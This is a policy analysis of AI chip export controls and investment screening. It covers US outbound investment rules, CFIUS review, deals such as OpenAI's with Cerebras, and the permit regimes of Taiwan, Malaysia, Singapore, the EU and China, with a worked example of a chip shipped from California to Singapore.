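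Under the programme, Treasury also treats a chip designer in Singapore as Chinese if Chinese shareholders own exactly half of it. BIS has not said whether it would do the same.

Investors have to apply these rules themselves. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that the department doesn't review deals case by case and won't publish a list of forbidden companies. When the rules took effect, the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. Treasury can also force an investor to sell. Publicly traded shares are generally exempt, so an American can buy ordinary shares in Alibaba even though it designs accelerators.

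In December 2025 Congress put the programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The law changed nothing immediately but requires new regulations by March 2027, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). It also extends the programme to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and requires Treasury to let investors ask confidentially whether a planned deal is prohibited.

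Treasury proposed those regulations on 22 October 2026 and invited comments until 7 December. The 2025 rules apply until Treasury issues a final version. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, whereas the present ban depends on a system's purpose or the computing power used to train it. If a company is on the Pentagon's 1260H list, the proposal would also ban investments in it that now require only notice.

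The AI ban could affect custom chips more than any change to the chip limits. Chinese operators that commission accelerators, such as ByteDance, usually develop AI models too. The ban could stop an American fund from buying a private stake in such an operator even if its chips were too slow to fall under 3A090. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has often relaxed technology controls. The rule would still exempt investments of $50,000 or less and many stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026).

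### When a customer becomes an investor

An operator that commissions a chip often pays long before delivery and sends its engineers to work with the designer's. Under both American programmes, whether this counts as investment depends mainly on whether the operator gets a stake in the designer, even if its payments finance the designer's whole business.

| Arrangement | Foreign operator, US designer (CFIUS) | US operator, private Chinese designer (outbound rules) |
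|---|---|---|
| Prepayment for chips | Not an investment | Not an investment, unless the aim is evasion |
| Joint design contract | Not an investment by itself | Not an investment by itself |
| Joint venture to design chips | Can be covered if a US business becomes part of it | Covered |
| Prepayment that converts into shares | Can be covered, at the latest on conversion | Covered when signed and again on conversion |
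| Shares with a board seat | Covered if the designer has critical technology | Covered |

In the right-hand column, "covered" means that the operator must notify Treasury or that the deal is prohibited, depending on the chip. The first two rows follow from how the rules define a deal. The CFIUS definition, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 800.249*, lists mergers, investments, joint ventures, certain long leases and the conversion of rights into shares, but not purchase contracts. Treasury likewise says in its answers on outbound investment that licensing, consulting and procurement contracts fall outside the programme unless companies use them to evade it.

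A supply contract can count as an investment if companies add financial terms to it. One company asked Treasury to exempt rights to convert into shares, which it said suppliers sometimes use to protect themselves if a customer or partner fails to perform. The final rule still covers these rights. It allows a lender to take shares as collateral for an ordinary loan, but seizing those shares later can count as an investment.

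OpenAI's contract with Cerebras combines several of these terms. According to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion, which Cerebras can repay in computing capacity, and received warrants to acquire up to 33.4 million non-voting shares. The companies also agreed to co-design future models for future Cerebras hardware. Neither CFIUS review nor the outbound investment rules apply, because both companies are American. If a Gulf operator signed the same contract, the warrants could bring it before CFIUS, and the co-design work could give the operator the access to technical information that makes a minority stake reviewable. If OpenAI signed it with a private Chinese designer, the outbound rules would cover the warrants but not the purchase of computing capacity. In either case, the co-design work could also need an export licence.

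### What review protects and what it costs

Supporters of ownership review argue that it covers risks that export licences miss. A licence can't govern how an owner uses its influence. A director could delay a product that American operators need, or push the company to serve a favoured customer, without transferring any design files. Export rules are also hard to apply to a company like Rain AI, whose early-stage technology might not yet have had a measurable TPP. The argument is weaker for design files, because showing a controlled design to a foreign investor can require an export licence even inside the United States.

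The law limits CFIUS to this gap. Before blocking a deal, the president must find that no other law provides "adequate and appropriate authority" to deal with the risk. Review is also less flexible than licensing, because clearance from CFIUS generally lasts, while BIS can tighten its rules every year, as it has done. If G42's relations with China changed, the safe harbor would limit what CFIUS could do about the shares, but BIS could still refuse to license the next shipment.

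The objection to these reviews is that small designers need patient investors and large customers, and often find both in the same foreign company. A five-month delay can put a start-up with six months of cash out of business. Even a successful review takes up managers' time and may deter other investors.

The Cerebras case gives this objection limited support. The review delayed its offering, but G42 remained a customer, revenue grew by 76% in 2025 and private investors supplied more money than the first offering would have raised. Rain found a replacement for Prosperity7, though the price isn't public, and Graphcore's sale went through. All three companies had attracted an investor, however, and there is no record of founders who never approached a Gulf fund because of CFIUS. The committee's statistics also don't separate chip start-ups from other businesses.

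Review seems easiest to justify when an investor wants a board seat or technical information, and hardest when the investor offers only money. The Cerebras deal suggests that designers can sometimes keep the investment by dropping those other terms. Treasury has also proposed a Known Investor Program, which could make filing easier for investors that often file with CFIUS. It would help a large sovereign fund more than a first-time investor, but start-ups that take the fund's money would also benefit from the shorter wait.

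On outbound investment, Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". Treasury's case rests less on the money than on accompanying benefits such as management help, contacts and access to talent. Treasury's argument is stronger because a Chinese chip designer can often replace American money with state funds but may find an experienced American investor's advice harder to replace.

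The effect is difficult to measure. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications across chips and AI in the programme's first 21 months. That could mean the rules had deterred investors, or that Americans had already lost interest in these companies. In either case, a wider ban would stop fewer deals now than it would have a decade ago.

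## Rules made by Taiwan, China and other governments

An operator that has met BIS's requirements may still need permission from the governments whose territory its chips pass through. Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore have their own export laws, and a US licence doesn't replace a permit under any of them. China can affect even shipments that don't pass through its territory, because its laws let it punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions on Chinese firms.

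BIS also relies on these governments for enforcement. Its agents can't search a warehouse in Taiwan or Malaysia without local help, and prosecutors there can bring charges only for violations of their own laws.

### Taiwan's lists and the proposed criminal penalties

Taiwan controls "strategic high-tech commodities" under its Foreign Trade Act. Exporters must check both a list of goods, which largely follows the European Union's list of dual-use items, and a list of foreign companies and organisations. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to the second list in June 2025, and Taiwanese firms now need government permission to do business with either, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times. US officials had told Taipei for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military.

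An earlier listing might not have stopped TSMC from making Huawei's dies, because Sophgo placed the orders in its own name. The list also has older gaps. A Taiwan-based researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) wants the government to review companies that Washington listed before 2022, but advises against adopting every US designation automatically.

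The gap in Taiwan's list of controlled goods is larger. In June 2026, sending AI chips to an unlisted Chinese company without US permission was not in itself a crime in Taiwan. Officials warned sellers that they might be breaking US rules, but prosecutors needed some other offence to charge them with. When Taiwan made its first known detentions of suspected chip smugglers in May 2026, the charge was falsifying documents. The authorities suspected that at least one batch of servers had already gone through Japan to Hong Kong.

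In October 2026 Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed that the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its controlled goods. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. The fine is less than the price of many AI servers, so the prison term is the main deterrent. Kung linked the plan to promises in the 2026 trade agreement with the United States, which cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry wants Taiwan's rules to match the US foreign direct product rule.

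The plan has not taken effect. On 6 December the ministry said it was "reviewing supporting measures" to expand its controls but gave no details, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*.

Bloomberg's sources expected Taiwan to restrict sales to all customers in China, but only of chips above a certain processing power. Whether that includes custom chips depends on how Taiwan measures processing power. The traditional measure on international control lists, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits wide. Many data-centre GPUs can do such arithmetic quickly because scientists need it for simulations, but a TPU works with much shorter numbers and would probably score close to zero. If Taiwan adopts the US measure, total processing performance, its list will cover both custom accelerators and GPUs. The list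 should also cover unpackaged dies, the form in which Sophgo's orders left TSMC.

The legal bureau of Taiwan's legislature wants controls to apply earlier, to stop goods from being exported by indirect routes, according to 台灣大紀元's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口 立院法制局：管制時點應提前*. A rule based only on the first destination would have missed servers sent to Japan.

Taiwan has reasons to hesitate before tightening controls on AI chip exports to China. Beijing accused Taiwan's government of "recklessly pushing for economic decoupling", according to a CGTN report that Taiwan Sun carried as *Taiwan's DPP slammed for plan to tighten AI chip exports to mainland*. Chips and parts for information technology make up more than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China, according to *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. Most of those goods are probably too slow to meet an AI threshold, but China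 could retaliate against any of them. Taiwan's leaders have also been reluctant to use chip exports to pressure other governments. In 2025 they restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over Taiwan's office there, but reversed the decision two days later.

蕃新聞 reports that the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte has put some orders for Southeast Asia on hold until it gets licences under the American rule. The region accounts for 20% to 25% of Gigabyte's server business, though the company says overall demand hasn't fallen. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are still assessing how the rule will affect their delivery times.

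### Malaysia's permit

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that companies need a strategic trade permit to export US-origin high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which can cover goods that aren't on Malaysia's control list. A company that knows or suspects such goods will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them. A data centre in Johor can receive accelerators without this permit but needs it to send them abroad.

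"US origin" is hard to apply to a chip designed in one country and made in another. The ministry clearly meant to include Nvidia's GPUs, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, so an American design is probably enough, and a TPU or Trainium would qualify. The test is less clear for an accelerator that a French operator designs and TSMC makes. BIS controls that chip because it is made with US technology, but a Malaysian official could reasonably conclude that it isn't of US origin.

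Malaysia's government accepted the November 2026 rule. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he would seek clarification on licensing and on services that data centres provide to third parties, and would then inform all 117 approved data-centre projects, AsiaOne reported. Companies also wanted help, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips illegally, and that it couldn't act on accusations without shipping records. The following day, a deputy minister promised a review of AI chip shipments with help from customs and other agencies, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

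Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts data-centre and cloud investment in Malaysia at RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, and identifies projects that depend on Chinese demand as the ones at risk. An American operator that uses its own accelerators there for its own models faces much less risk.

On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition under which chips that American companies produce in Malaysia could go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He would not accept the same limit for Chinese or other foreign companies, which he said must remain free to make chips in Malaysia for their own markets. BIS's summary of the November rule contains no such condition, and Anwar described it as the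 current position in negotiations. The condition may concern factories that American firms own, or it may be a loose description of something narrower. Until one of the governments publishes the terms, an operator can't tell whether "chips produced" would include servers that a Taiwanese contractor assembles in Malaysia.

Even if Washington agrees to Anwar's exception for Chinese companies, the exception wouldn't release them from US law. A Chinese operator that had its own 3A090 accelerator packaged in Malaysia could have Malaysia's approval and still face the presumption that someone broke US rules in making the chip.

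### Singapore's approach

Singapore requires permits under its Strategic Goods (Control) Act to export listed goods, and in many cases to tranship them or carry them through the country. Its list is based on international agreements, so it doesn't match the US list entry for entry. Ministers have said that Singapore isn't obliged to enforce another country's unilateral controls but won't tolerate deception by companies that operate there. Following that approach, prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with fraud rather than illegal shipment, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. Taiwan's first case also concerned an alleged lie about the goods.

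In Singapore, false paperwork is therefore more dangerous for an operator than a mistake about US classification. An operator that declares its own accelerators as ordinary servers, because no public data sheet contradicts the description, risks prosecution in both Singapore and the United States.

Singapore and the United States have agreed to keep in contact about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations, as AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports. Singapore can offer that cooperation in return for the "trusted access" it has sought for its companies since the November rule.

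### South Korea, Japan and the European Union

South Korea, Japan and nearly all EU countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on common lists of dual-use goods. New entries need unanimous consent and Russia is a member, so governments that want to control newer technology have increasingly acted alone or in small groups. Japan, which already controlled chipmaking equipment, added technology for the latest generation of transistors to its list in 2024. South Korea's trade ministry licenses exports of strategic goods, though US rules are probably the tighter limit on memory sold to Chinese chip designers. The EU has a common list, but national authorities issue the licences, and most listed goods can move between member countries without one. In September 2025 the European Commission announced additions that included "advanced computing integrated circuits", so an operator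 sending accelerators out of Germany should check the current European entries separately from the US entry, 3A090. Japan, South Korea and the EU do not appear to have copied the US test, which looks at where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

### Foreign chips inside China

China restricts its own companies' purchases of American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 and pointed to proposals in Washington for chips that report their location. In August Bloomberg reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

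China's firmest limit applies to data centres with state funding. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told them to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. The government didn't publish this guidance, so its exact terms are uncertain.

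Google and Amazon lose little directly, since they don't sell accelerators in China and US officials would normally refuse the licences. But if a Chinese buyer had state funding, the guidance would close even the narrow export route that BIS opened in January 2026. The Chinese regulator might also worry more about a TPU than a GPU, because outsiders have studied Nvidia's chips for years, while a custom accelerator comes with software and firmware that its operator controls.

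The guidance gives Chinese operators a protected market for their own designs, but the published accounts don't define a foreign chip. If ByteDance designs an accelerator in Beijing and Samsung manufactures it in South Korea, it is unclear whether the chip counts as Chinese. A strict official could exclude it because a foreign foundry made it and could stop making it at any time. A chip made by SMIC avoids that doubt, so the guidance may push operators towards Chinese foundries even when BIS would allow them to use a foreign one.

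### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, software agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. Technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that its aims included preventing misuse.

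Until the final list takes effect, the proposal requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The part on clusters could affect a Chinese operator that wants to use its own accelerators abroad. Suppose Alibaba built a data centre in Malaysia around its own chips. The valuable knowledge would include how to connect thousands of accelerators, divide a training job between them and keep it running when some fail. If the final list covers that knowledge, Alibaba would need China's permission to transfer it to a Malaysian subsidiary or partner. US law would also apply if the chips met the limits of 3A090. A foreign company that only rented the finished cluster might not need the technology or a Chinese licence, if officials treat the rental like access to a model.

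China has tried to extend its controls to foreign-made goods too. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with individual review for certain advanced chips. These requirements closely resembled the US foreign direct product rule. China suspended them the following month as part of the trade truce, which is now expected to run out on 10 January 2027, according to 蕃新聞. If China revived the requirements, a foundry in Taiwan working for an American operator could need Chinese approval.

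In April 2026 China also introduced extraterritorial rules for retaliating against foreign sanctions. A foundry that refuses a Chinese designer's order because BIS requires a licence is obeying US law, but China could treat the refusal as support for foreign sanctions. Published accounts don't show China using the April rules against a foundry for such a refusal. A researcher at Taiwan's Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research warned that the rules could put Taiwanese engineers stationed in cities such as Shanghai at greater risk of being prosecuted or stopped from leaving China.

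### From California to Singapore

Take an American operator with BIS approval as a chip designer. Its engineers in California design an accelerator in the stricter US tier, TSMC makes and packages it in Taiwan, a contractor assembles the servers in Malaysia, and the operator installs them in its own data centre in Singapore. No Chinese company has a stake in any of the firms. The permissions look like this:

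| Step | United States | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Layout file goes to TSMC | Controlled technology, but normally no licence for Taiwan | Normally no permit |
| Memory goes from South Korea to Taiwan | Subject to US law, but normally no licence | South Korea's trade ministry, if the memory is on its list |
| Chips go from Taiwan to Malaysia | Manufacturing exception | Taiwan's trade administration checks listed companies now, and may require a permit after the planned change |
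| Servers go from Malaysia to Singapore | No licence if the shipper reports to BIS | Malaysia's trade ministry issues a strategic trade permit |
| Servers arrive and start work | Licence needed if Chinese groups will use more than 12,000,000 TPP | Singapore Customs handles the import and may require a permit if the servers leave again |

BIS has a role in every row, although the chips never enter the United States. But Malaysia's permit may be the only one the operator certainly has to apply for in this example. If the operator were Singaporean, it would probably need US licences as well.

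The rules conflict most clearly on shipments from Malaysia to Singapore. BIS allows an American company to make them, and Malaysia has a permit for them, but under the condition that Anwar described, the servers would go to the United States instead. If that condition covers contract assembly, the operator could ship the servers to California and then export them to Singapore, but this would add two ocean crossings with no obvious security benefit. Moving assembly to Taiwan would be more sensible, and an operator signing a contract with a Malaysian plant now should reserve the right to move it there.

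A shipper may also describe the same server differently to each government. It might tell BIS that the server holds a 3A090.a chip, Malaysia that the chip is of US origin, and Singapore that the server comes from Malaysia. All three statements can be true, because each answers a different legal question, but a customs officer comparing the papers could suspect fraud. The operator should give every shipper the same technical description and explain the differences in advance.

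A server operator that also does business in China faces a further conflict. To stay under the US limit, it might refuse a Chinese group computing time in Singapore. The group could then complain to Beijing under China's rules against foreign sanctions, and the operator would have to disobey one government or give up the business that exposes it to one of them. Singapore would probably not object to the refusal.

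Chips sent for repair pass through the same jurisdictions again. A failed accelerator sent from Singapore to TSMC through the Malaysian plant may need a Singaporean permit to leave Singapore, a Malaysian one to leave the plant and, after the planned change, a Taiwanese one to come back. The operator can avoid the Malaysian permits by flying the chip directly between Singapore and Taiwan, unless the repair requires the Malaysian plant.
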